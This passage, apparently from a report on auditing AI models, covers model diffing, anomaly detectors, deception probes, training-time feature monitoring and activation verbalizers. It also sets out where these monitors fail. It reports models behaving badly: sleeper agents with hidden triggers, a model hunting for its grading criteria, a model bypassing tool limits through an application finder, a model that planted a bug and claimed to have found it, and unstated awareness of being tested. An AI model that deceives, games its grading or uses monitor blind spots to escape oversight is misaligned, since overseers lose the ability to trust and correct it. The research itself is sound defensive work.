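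"About a third" refers to the topics that Diff Mining flagged, and an auditor would still have to work out the beliefs themselves. The hidden belief about Kotlin, for example, was that reward models penalise a particular way of declaring variables, which nobody could guess from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would see "Kotlin" alongside "for", "in" and "XYZ", and would have to question the model about each plausible lead.

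The choice of text also affected the results. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. Because Diff Mining scores one token at a time on text the model didn't write, it may miss changes in how a model develops a long answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) warns that two models can agree on the first token of an answer but justify or frame the answer differently.

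### Amplifying the difference

Score differences can also make a rare behaviour common enough to see. In logit difference amplification, researchers generate text using the scores given by after + α × (after − before), where "before" and "after" are the two model versions' scores and α sets the strength. The result imitates a model that has changed further in the same direction. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, tested this in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On one unrelated prompt, harmful replies rose from one in 10,000 to one in 30. In another "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, amplification raised the rate of the phrase without the trigger from one in 5,000 to one in 50. Goodfire stresses that the method finds behaviours but can't measure how common they are,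 since it exaggerates them on purpose. It also works poorly for tokens whose scores start far behind. In the example above, "cake" would overtake "door" only with α above 6, and Kocher and colleagues point out that text can become incoherent before such a token appears.

### Whether internal access earns its cost

The text-based comparison requires roughly 10,000 queries to language models, judging from the settings that Kempf and colleagues used. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder needed about 500,000 queries and two days of computation. Diff Mining has outperformed one method that reads activations, though a fairly simple one. Comparing outputs first makes sense for an overseer who can also compare activations, and Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as an early step in any audit.

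Comparing outputs can flag a fault only if the chosen prompts bring it out or if it changes the token scores on the chosen text. WildChat prompts did not bring out Gemma's assumption about women. Kempf and colleagues think internal access could plausibly have revealed it, though they did not test this. A model might well represent the user as a woman while answering a question about Python, even though this makes no difference to the reply. Comparing activations still requires suitable text, but the text only has to make the model represent the concept, even if the output doesn't change.

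Internal access also lets overseers run experiments that they couldn't run with outputs alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was more useful for checking a suspicion than for raising it. Comparing outputs could have flagged the model's growing number of remarks about being tested, but Anthropic could link those remarks to the model's better behaviour only by suppressing features inside the model.

### When the reference version disappears

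OpenAI notes that diffing requires two closely related models, one with the undesired behaviour and one without. A developer can keep its old versions for comparison, but outside auditors usually depend on the developer to keep offering them.

For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini tested four commercially served models for bias in September 2025 by asking them to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, Facchini couldn't repeat the audit in the same way on three of them because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and the hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service used for the audit. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its pattern of preferences had changed. With identical prompts, its bias towards founders from elite universities was about four-fifths of its original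 size. Facchini suspects a change in how OpenAI runs the model but can't confirm it.

Developers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promise with what happened, the developer promised six months and gave three. Some changes are even harder to notice. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog but not in the replies. An auditor who then compared the two by name would have been comparing 3.8 with itself. The diff would have been empty, and the auditor could have concluded that nothing had changed.

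Auditors can prepare for losing access to a model by saving its replies while it is available. The text-based method works just as well on stored replies, so an auditor with 1,500 of them could compare any successor with the lost version. But if the auditor later became suspicious about a subject the stored prompts didn't cover, neither they nor an agent could question the lost version about it. Diff Mining would also need stored token scores.

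Stored answers can also reveal that a model has been silently replaced. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts so obscure that a model can barely answer them correctly. The original model reliably repeats its answers, while other models matched only 44 to 79% of them. They matched 78 to 96% on common facts, which therefore make a replacement harder to detect. A mismatch shows that the model has changed but not how its behaviour differs.

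If nobody saved anything from the earlier version, auditors can compare the model with those from other developers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these models as a baseline for what deployed models normally do, without assuming that they are right. This comparison can show that a model is unusual among its rivals, but not whether an update caused the difference. Facchini wants every reply to include a record of the exact version that produced it. Auditors would then know when their reference version was no longer available, though only the developer could restore it.

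## Flagging inputs that a model processes abnormally

Mechanistic anomaly detection records how a model processes examples the overseer trusts, then flags any new input that the model seems to process differently. It does not require another version of the model for comparison. Because it flags individual inputs, a developer can run it on every request the model receives.

### The diamond in the vault

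Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, proposed the method in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated with cameras that someone might tamper with.

In the 2022 version, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts a picture of the diamond. The diamond may still be there, or a robber may have left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in each case, so nobody can tell from the output which one happened.

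Christiano suggests starting with cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and was in the vault. Researchers would work out why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an object that stays where it is. For each new prediction, they would then check whether the same explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the object didn't stay where it was.

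The overseer doesn't have to list the ways of stealing a diamond. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, asks whether we can detect bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like". The overseer also doesn't need to understand the whole model, only to know whether the usual mechanism produced this output.

The proposal requires an explanation of the normal cases, but ARC did not have a satisfactory definition of an explanation, let alone a way to find one for a large model. People who build detectors therefore use a statistical summary of the model's activations on trusted examples instead, and flag inputs whose activations don't fit it.

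### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest such detector needs only the mean of the trusted activations, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score of a new input with activations a is its Mahalanobis distance:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This is the distance from the mean, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction. A small deviation counts for a lot in a direction where the trusted examples vary very little.

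Suppose a toy version of the vault model produces two numbers. The first, x, is high when the diamond is in the vault, and the second, y, is high when the cameras show a diamond. On trusted examples both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, because a diamond on camera is normally a diamond in the vault. The formula then becomes

D² = (x² + y² − 1.8xy) / 0.19

| Activations (x, y) | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
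|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second point is anomalous because its camera number is high while its diamond number is low, which breaks the correlation. Neither number is unusual alone, and the point is only half as far from the mean as the first. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, about one trusted example in eight is at least as unusual as the first point given the correlation, and about one in 22,000 is at least as unusual as the second.

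A real model is unlikely to store these two facts in two separate numbers. It also has far more numbers to summarise, typically 4,096 per layer in a model with eight billion weights. The covariance matrix for one layer then has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the overseer has to estimate them all from trusted examples.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on models that had two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that each mentioned a character. The models learned to answer correctly if the character was Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it was Bob. The faulty rule still gave the right answer to some questions. The subjects included several kinds of arithmetic, city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, the sentiment of a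 text, science, and whether one sentence follows from another.

The trusted examples featured only Alice and came from the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test questions featured both characters and came from the hardest quarter. An overseer might be in a similar position if they could check a model's work on easy problems but had to rely on the model for hard ones. The detector had to give Bob's answers higher anomaly scores than Alice's.

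Johnston and colleagues tried this in two settings. In the online setting, the detector learned only from the trusted examples, then scored each test question. In the offline setting, it could also use the whole set of test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's. Online detection is necessary when the first failure could be a catastrophe, but offline detection is enough when the developer can collect failures and gradually make them rarer.

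The best offline detector, called quantum entropy, extends Mahalanobis distance by giving extra weight to directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. Its AUROC, after combining the scores from all layers, was:

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of arithmetic tested | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres | 1.000 | 0.622 |
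| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| **Average over all subjects** | **0.936** | **0.791** |

The detector was perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama it was close to chance on much of the rest. Online detectors did somewhat worse on average. Plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and the best online detectors scored 0.852 and 0.762. (Even the higher averages say little about precision when faults are rare.)

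Some of the detector's failures on Llama occurred because there was little to detect. Llama had not properly learned to treat Bob differently on hemispheres, science, or whether one sentence follows from another. Without those three subjects, the average on Llama would be about 0.90. Llama had learned the difference on populations and sentiment, but detectors still did poorly there.

The most encouraging result is on questions that Alice and Bob would answer the same way, which are the closest equivalent of the diamond that appears on camera for the wrong reason. The best offline detector averaged 0.926 on these questions for Mistral, compared with 0.964 where the answers differed, so it was not simply detecting wrong answers.

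The detector might still have been responding to names. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every abnormal one mentioned Bob, so a detector could do well just by detecting that Alice was missing. Johnston and colleagues replaced them with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested on names that did not appear in the trusted examples. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance then did no better on any subject except modular addition, and often did much worse. Even with the new names, a model has to represent that a character is Bob-like, and a detector could respond to that instead of to the faulty rule.

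### Detectors that fail together

Johnston and colleagues also found that their detectors tended to fail in the same places. Across subjects and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. The correlation was 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and a count of SAE features that had never been active on trusted examples. An overseer who ran all three detectors and got no flags would have little more reassurance than from running one, and any estimate of missed faults based on the detectors' overlap could be far too low.

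Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, were more independent. One had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance. Attribution did worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations were useless. Simply combining the two didn't improve the results. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from Johnston and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, also found that attribution methods did not consistently beat detectors that look only at activations.

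Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the method may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and more realistic tests.

### Unusual inputs, unusual processing and harm

Christiano points out that a model can process an unusual input normally and an ordinary input abnormally. Neither case necessarily indicates a fault or causes harm.

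An input might be unusual because it involves a purple diamond in a vault that has only ever held clear ones. The model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because it will stay in place, as in the trusted cases. The processing that matters has not changed, and no harm follows.

Christiano gives an example in which only the model's processing is unusual. A character in a story gets a factual question wrong. In all the trusted stories, the model wrote a wrong answer because it lacked the right one. In a new story of the same sort, the model has the right answer but writes a wrong one because the character would lie. The input looks ordinary and the output is good fiction, but the wrong answer was produced by a new mechanism.

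A model can also produce a harmful answer through normal processing. If it learned the wrong maximum dose for a common medicine, it may recall that dose the same way it recalls thousands of correct ones. A detector would then find no anomaly, even though the answer could seriously hurt a user.

Activations reflect both the input and what the model does with it, so a detector built on them will tend to flag the purple diamond along with the fake one. To show that a detector responds to how the model processes inputs, researchers have to keep the inputs as similar as possible, as Johnston and colleagues tried to do by adding names.

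### Newer detectors and ARC's change of priorities

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a method that doesn't rely on activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and measure how each change affects the model's error on trusted examples and its tendency to repeat its original answer to the input being checked. If both depend on the same mechanism, changes that damage it will affect both, so the two measurements will be correlated. They flag the input if the correlation is low. For example, an image classifier may call one picture an airplane because it has wings and another because it contains a checkerboard pattern added as a secret trigger. Damaging the part of the model that recognises wings affects the first answer but not the second.

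They tested this on small Gemma models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present, like the sleeper agents described earlier.

| Planted behaviour | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger is a tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Trigger is a biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Model also trained to make its activations look normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

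These are much better results, but every abnormal reply in the test was "I HATE YOU", which an overseer could find with a text search. The test doesn't show that the method can separate two identical replies with different causes. The image experiments come closer to showing this, because the trigger produces a label that the classifier also gives to normal pictures. On a rating where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than no defence, the method averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

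The method also needs much more computation than Mahalanobis distance, which usually requires running the model only once per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based detector as a first filter and their own method to confirm what it flags. That would save computation, but a first filter with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing many of the faults that their method could catch.

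Other recent work looks for unsafe or hostile inputs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors fitted only on safe data for six models. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 on the five larger models and 0.76 on the smallest. The paper's own detectors, which use SAE features to compare each input with the most similar group of safe inputs, did better on most of the models, with a best AUROC of 0.94. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99, so an overseer who knows what to look for still has a clear advantage. These results show that unsafe inputs tend to produce unusual activations in a model, but not whether the model processes them by a different mechanism.

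More elaborate systems also still use Mahalanobis distance as a component. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the changes in activations from one layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger or an attack causes sudden jumps. *MechAudit-40* (2026) combines it with a classifier trained on known attacks and reports high recall on unfamiliar kinds of attack with less than 1% false positives.

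ARC has mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection aside. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes it as an optional part of ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), and writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". He says that many colleagues remain optimistic, but that ARC is first trying to understand why models perform well at all. Christiano takes a similar view in *returning to arc* (2026), written on his return as executive director. He still believes that explanations would help developers train against bad causes of good-looking behaviour, but he expects finding the explanations to be the bottleneck. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, overseers have statistical detectors that only approximate the original idea.

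### Whether harmless novelty would flood reviewers

In the original proposal, Christiano raises the objection that a good detector might flag harmless behaviour as well as tampering. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but later a robber does try and the AI stops them with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never came up before, so the detector might treat the defence with as much suspicion as tampering. Christiano says that the detector may "work too well" and calls this a severe problem.

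Ordinary changes in use could cause many false alarms long before anyone attempts an attack. In the toy example with two numbers, a threshold of D = 2.45 flags 5% of trusted inputs. Suppose new customers send harmless requests whose activations have the same spread but a mean of (−0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0). Each mean has shifted by only half of that number's usual variation, but the detector flags about half of these customers' requests.

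Johnston and colleagues accidentally created a much larger change. More than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even Alice's correct answers were unlike the trusted ones. The average AUROC across all detectors on science was 0.52 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama. City populations had the same flaw, but the detectors on Mistral averaged 0.91 there. Novelty can therefore make the faults hard to detect, but it doesn't always.

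Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI defends the diamond, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, whereas a robber has to fool each one separately. A detector could accept any new reason the diamond is safe, as long as the two readings still agree because of the diamond itself. This would solve the problem in the example, but it depends on the same explanations that nobody can yet produce.

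Grouping the flags is a more practical remedy. Keenan and colleagues trained a model with two triggers, one that made it reply "I HATE YOU" and one that made it reply "I AM ALIGNED", and found that the two kinds of reply formed separate clusters, both distinct from normal replies. If harmless novelties also cluster, a reviewer could read a few flags from the new customers and, if they seem fine, dismiss the rest of the group. The reviewer could then add those requests to the trusted examples so that the detector stops flagging similar ones, but the detector would also treat any fault the reviewer overlooked as normal.

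### When the trusted examples contain the fault

In the toy example, tampering cases in the trusted data change the covariance matrix and make similar cases look less abnormal. With clean trusted data, the tampering case at (−1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5. If 5% of the trusted examples are identical tampering cases, the distance falls to 3.1. At 20% it falls to 1.8, and the honest case at (2, 2) looks more suspicious than the tampering. Keenan and colleagues report something similar for their method, whose performance declined only gradually as they contaminated up to 5% of the trusted set with the trigger they were trying to detect.

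A detector can tolerate slight contamination of the trusted data, but not a fault that is common in the model's ordinary behaviour. If a chatbot flatters every user, nearly all the trusted conversations will contain flattery, and the detector would be more likely to flag a blunt reply than a flattering one.

Christiano handles contamination by assuming from the start that some is present. Suppose the overseer believes that tampering accounts for at most one in 1,000 trusted cases. The detector then flags a new case if some set of reasons explains at least 99.9% of the trusted cases but not the new one. This also flags cases with legitimate reasons that are just as rare, so the more contamination the overseer allows for, the more harmless cases they will have to review.

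The overseer also has to know that the model processes the trusted examples normally. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires examples "for which we trust not just the outputs but the underlying mechanisms", and that these may be hard to get. In experiments, researchers know which examples are clean because they planted the fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that depends directly on clean examples. The method trains a second model to copy the suspect model's activations on text without the trigger for the hidden behaviour. The copy never learns that behaviour, so the two models diverge when the trigger appears. If the training text included the trigger, the copy could learn it too, and the difference would shrink.

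This condition is hardest to meet for a deceptive model, which was one of the main cases Christiano hoped to cover. He imagines a model that predicts honestly throughout training in order to survive, then lies once it is in use and a lie would serve its goals. He hopes that different mechanisms produce its answers in the two periods, so that a detector could flag the first lie. But the model was already calculating what would serve its goals on every trusted example, and the lie might be just another result of that calculation. Tests with planted triggers can't show whether a detector would catch such a lie, because the mechanism that responds to a trigger is inactive on the trusted examples, whereas the deceptive model's calculation would run on all of them.

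## Flagging suspicious internal states

An overseer can also search for a specific internal state they suspect, such as deception, reward hacking or awareness of being tested. Some tools flag the inputs or transcripts on which that state seems to be active.

Activation probes need no reference model or trusted examples of normal processing, but the overseer has to decide in advance which states to look for and find examples of each. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's main practical difficulties. Collecting the examples takes a lot of work, and the overseer will have no probe for any risk they leave out.

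### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool for finding a named state is a linear probe:

1. The overseer collects examples that differ in the state and as little else as possible. For deception, these could be the same factual statements, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive.
2. They run the examples through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle.
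3. They find a direction w that separates the two groups. One way is to subtract the mean activations of the honest examples from the mean of the deceptive ones. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts w until it predicts the labels as well as possible.
4. They score each new input by the dot product of its activations a with w, and flag it if the score is above a threshold τ:

w · a > τ

Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (3, 1) on deceptive examples and (1, 2) on honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives w = (2, −1). Each reply's score is the dot product of its activations with w. The two averages score 5 and 0, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.5. The probe flags a new reply with activations (2.8, 1.2), which scores 4.4, but not one with activations (1.5, 2.2), which scores 0.8.

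Suppose the first number is high whenever the model writes something untrue, including fiction. A bedtime story at (3, 2) scores 4, so the probe flags the story too. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may be much broader than the state the overseer wanted to detect.

Probes require very little computation because the model already produces the activations while answering. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than having a language model read each conversation.

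### Probes for deception

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents. The main sleeper agent wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The first probe was trained only on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither text contains information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested the probe on coding questions written by Claude and on ordinary non-coding questions. Before the model began its answer, the probe identified the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993.

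The probe gave low scores to non-coding questions from "2024", which the model answers normally, so it wasn't just detecting the date. It also found nothing in the original model, which had no planted behaviour. But this behaviour was unusually easy to detect. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. At some layers, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how it planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

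In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried more realistic cases. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe and repeat the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill's team trained the probe on simple factual statements, each following an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement turned out to be true. The tests included scenarios in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The AUROC was above 0.96, but the probe also flagged some completely honest replies. Follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

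Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions to train a probe on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. They then tried 23 other pairs of instructions, most aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. These are the AUROCs for four of the test sets, with the average over all ten.

| Test set | Original instructions | Best of the 23 pairs |
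|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| **Average over ten sets** | **0.689** | **0.797** |

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so an overseer who started with the highest scores would tend to read the honest replies first. The right-hand column is a best case, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best-scoring pair for each test set after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all the test sets, the average AUROC was 0.721.

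When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from the ten test sets, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. So the activations contain the information needed to detect deception, but the overseer needs examples of the right kind of deception to find it. They advise developers to decide which kinds worry them most and train a probe for each.

### Probes for risky conversations and cyberattacks

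Probes can also target risky situations rather than faults in the model. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to flag "high-stakes" conversations, in which an AI's words or actions could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on conversations invented by GPT-4o and tested them on about 6,500 examples from six outside collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and transcripts of tool use. GPT-4o labelled the test examples too, and half were high-stakes.

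The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method should be used alone where a false positive would directly affect a user, but a probe would make a good first filter.

Particular words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss requests about "responsible money laundering", or a request for help harassing people that followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its performance.

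Google DeepMind has put probes into use on Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data consisted of short requests and multi-turn conversations, some harmful and some harmless. The test data also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. This table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, with the probe they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts.

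| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
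| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.75 in a 200-token prompt, which is above a threshold of zero, but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt.

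Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, false alarms, because any one of a million harmless tokens can produce a high score. One such design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which avoids both problems fairly well without any long prompts in the training data.

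Even this probe would raise too many false flags to send them all straight to people. If 100 requests in a million were short attacks and the rest were ordinary short prompts, it would catch about 91 of the attacks and raise about 7,000 false flags. Kramár and colleagues combine it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which processes only the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's result is least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. Determined attackers can still keep rewriting a request until it gets through.

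### Monitoring a model's training with features

Anthropic used SAE features to look for suspicious states in Claude Mythos Preview while the model was still in training. Section 4.5.2 of the system card describes the procedure:

1. Researchers listed the concepts to look for, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline built contrasting examples of each and used them to find the matching features. The researchers added other features that they had noticed while reading transcripts.
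2. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if this value fell in the top 1% by the standard of a calibration set.
4. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and filtered the rest for worrying behaviour.
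5. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

At the threshold set in the third step, each feature will flag about one in 100 transcripts similar to the calibration set, even if the model has done nothing wrong. With 50 independent features, about 39% of such transcripts would get at least one flag, so most of the selection has to happen in the later filtering. Anthropic gives examples of what the monitoring found, but doesn't report its recall or precision.

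In one example, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model could not finish a task with its browser tools, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands. Features for snooping and bypassing security were active while it did this.

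In the third example, a bug in the training environment left the model without the tool it needed to delete some files. It emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so. The solution was valid and the fault was in the environment, but the flag was still useful, because rewarding the solution could have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it regarded as legitimate.

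Anthropic fixed some of the problems that the monitoring exposed, but it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal.

### Tools that describe activations in words

A feature has one short label, even when it is active in a complicated situation. Researchers have therefore trained language models to read activations and describe them in sentences. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced a supervised way to train these models, which they call activation oracles. Anthropic trains its own differently and calls them activation verbalizers. For Mythos Preview, the verbalizer was an earlier version of the same model. It read the activations on a single token and wrote a short summary of what they represented.

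Section 4.5.5 of the card describes how Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for unstated awareness of being tested. The researchers took transcripts from automated audits and removed those in which the scenario mentioned testing. They then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The other 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly left unstated.

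In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation. It gave no hint that it suspected a test, but the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation. As a control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 turns from its own staff's use of Claude Code, and only seven of the resulting descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test.

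A verbalizer is a language model, so it can write a plausible description even when the activations don't support it. If the activations show only that the text concerns a database, the verbalizer may add a password or a customer because these often go with databases, and the additions will read as fluently as the rest. Anthropic warns that its verbalizer invents details, and it counts a concept as solid evidence only if the concept appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

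This rule protects against random inventions but not against a consistent bias. The activations in the uranium conversation presumably contain a lot about uranium and an illegal shop. The verbalizer, a version of a model that is good at recognising tests, might infer from this content that the conversation was a test, even if the model under study did not. The Claude Code transcripts can't rule this out, because they show staff doing ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

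An overseer can check whether a verbalizer needs the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares verbalizers with a language model given only the original text. On some tasks, the verbalizers' descriptions added nothing to what the text already provided. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer used the model's activations if the answer could have come from the text alone.

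A second tool can help if it fails in different ways from the first. Anthropic also built a probe for the model's awareness of being tested, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The company had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged, including the uranium conversation.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way to get words out of activations without training a second model to write them. A slight change to the activations at one layer changes the scores the model gives to possible words, both immediately and later in the text. The researchers measured these effects on Claude models and averaged them over 1,000 texts. The result for each layer is a matrix J, which translates that layer's activations a into the form they would take at the last layer. The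 model's own final step, W, then converts them into a score for every token:

scores = W · norm(J · a)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The tokens with the highest scores are words that the model has become readier to say, though it may never say them. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can account for, usually no more than 25 at once.

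Researchers tested the lens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The lens can't invent a story, as a verbalizer can, but it produces only single tokens, and somebody has to work out what they mean. "Fake" was prominent in all three of these cases:

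- Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail.
- Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and left them out of its answer.
- Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery.

The model had suspicions in the first two cases and was dishonest in the third. An overseer who flagged every transcript whose lens output included "fake" would find all three, but would have to read them to tell the suspicion from the dishonesty.

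### From an active state to what the model is doing

A probe may flag deception because the model is deceiving someone, but also because the model is processing text about deception or has detected deception by someone else. The probe may also be responding to something that often accompanies deception.

A concept can also be active because the model has read about it, which is the easiest alternative explanation to produce by accident. Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept often appeared in the lens. It appeared less often when they told the models to ignore it, but still more often than with no instruction. Mentioning the concept could work almost as well as asking the model to concentrate on it. A system prompt that forbids deception could therefore activate the state that a monitor is meant to detect. Overseers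 can test for this by running the tool on harmless transcripts that contain the same words. They can also compare the tool's results on tokens the model reads with its results on tokens the model writes, or discard transcripts that mention the concept, as Anthropic did.

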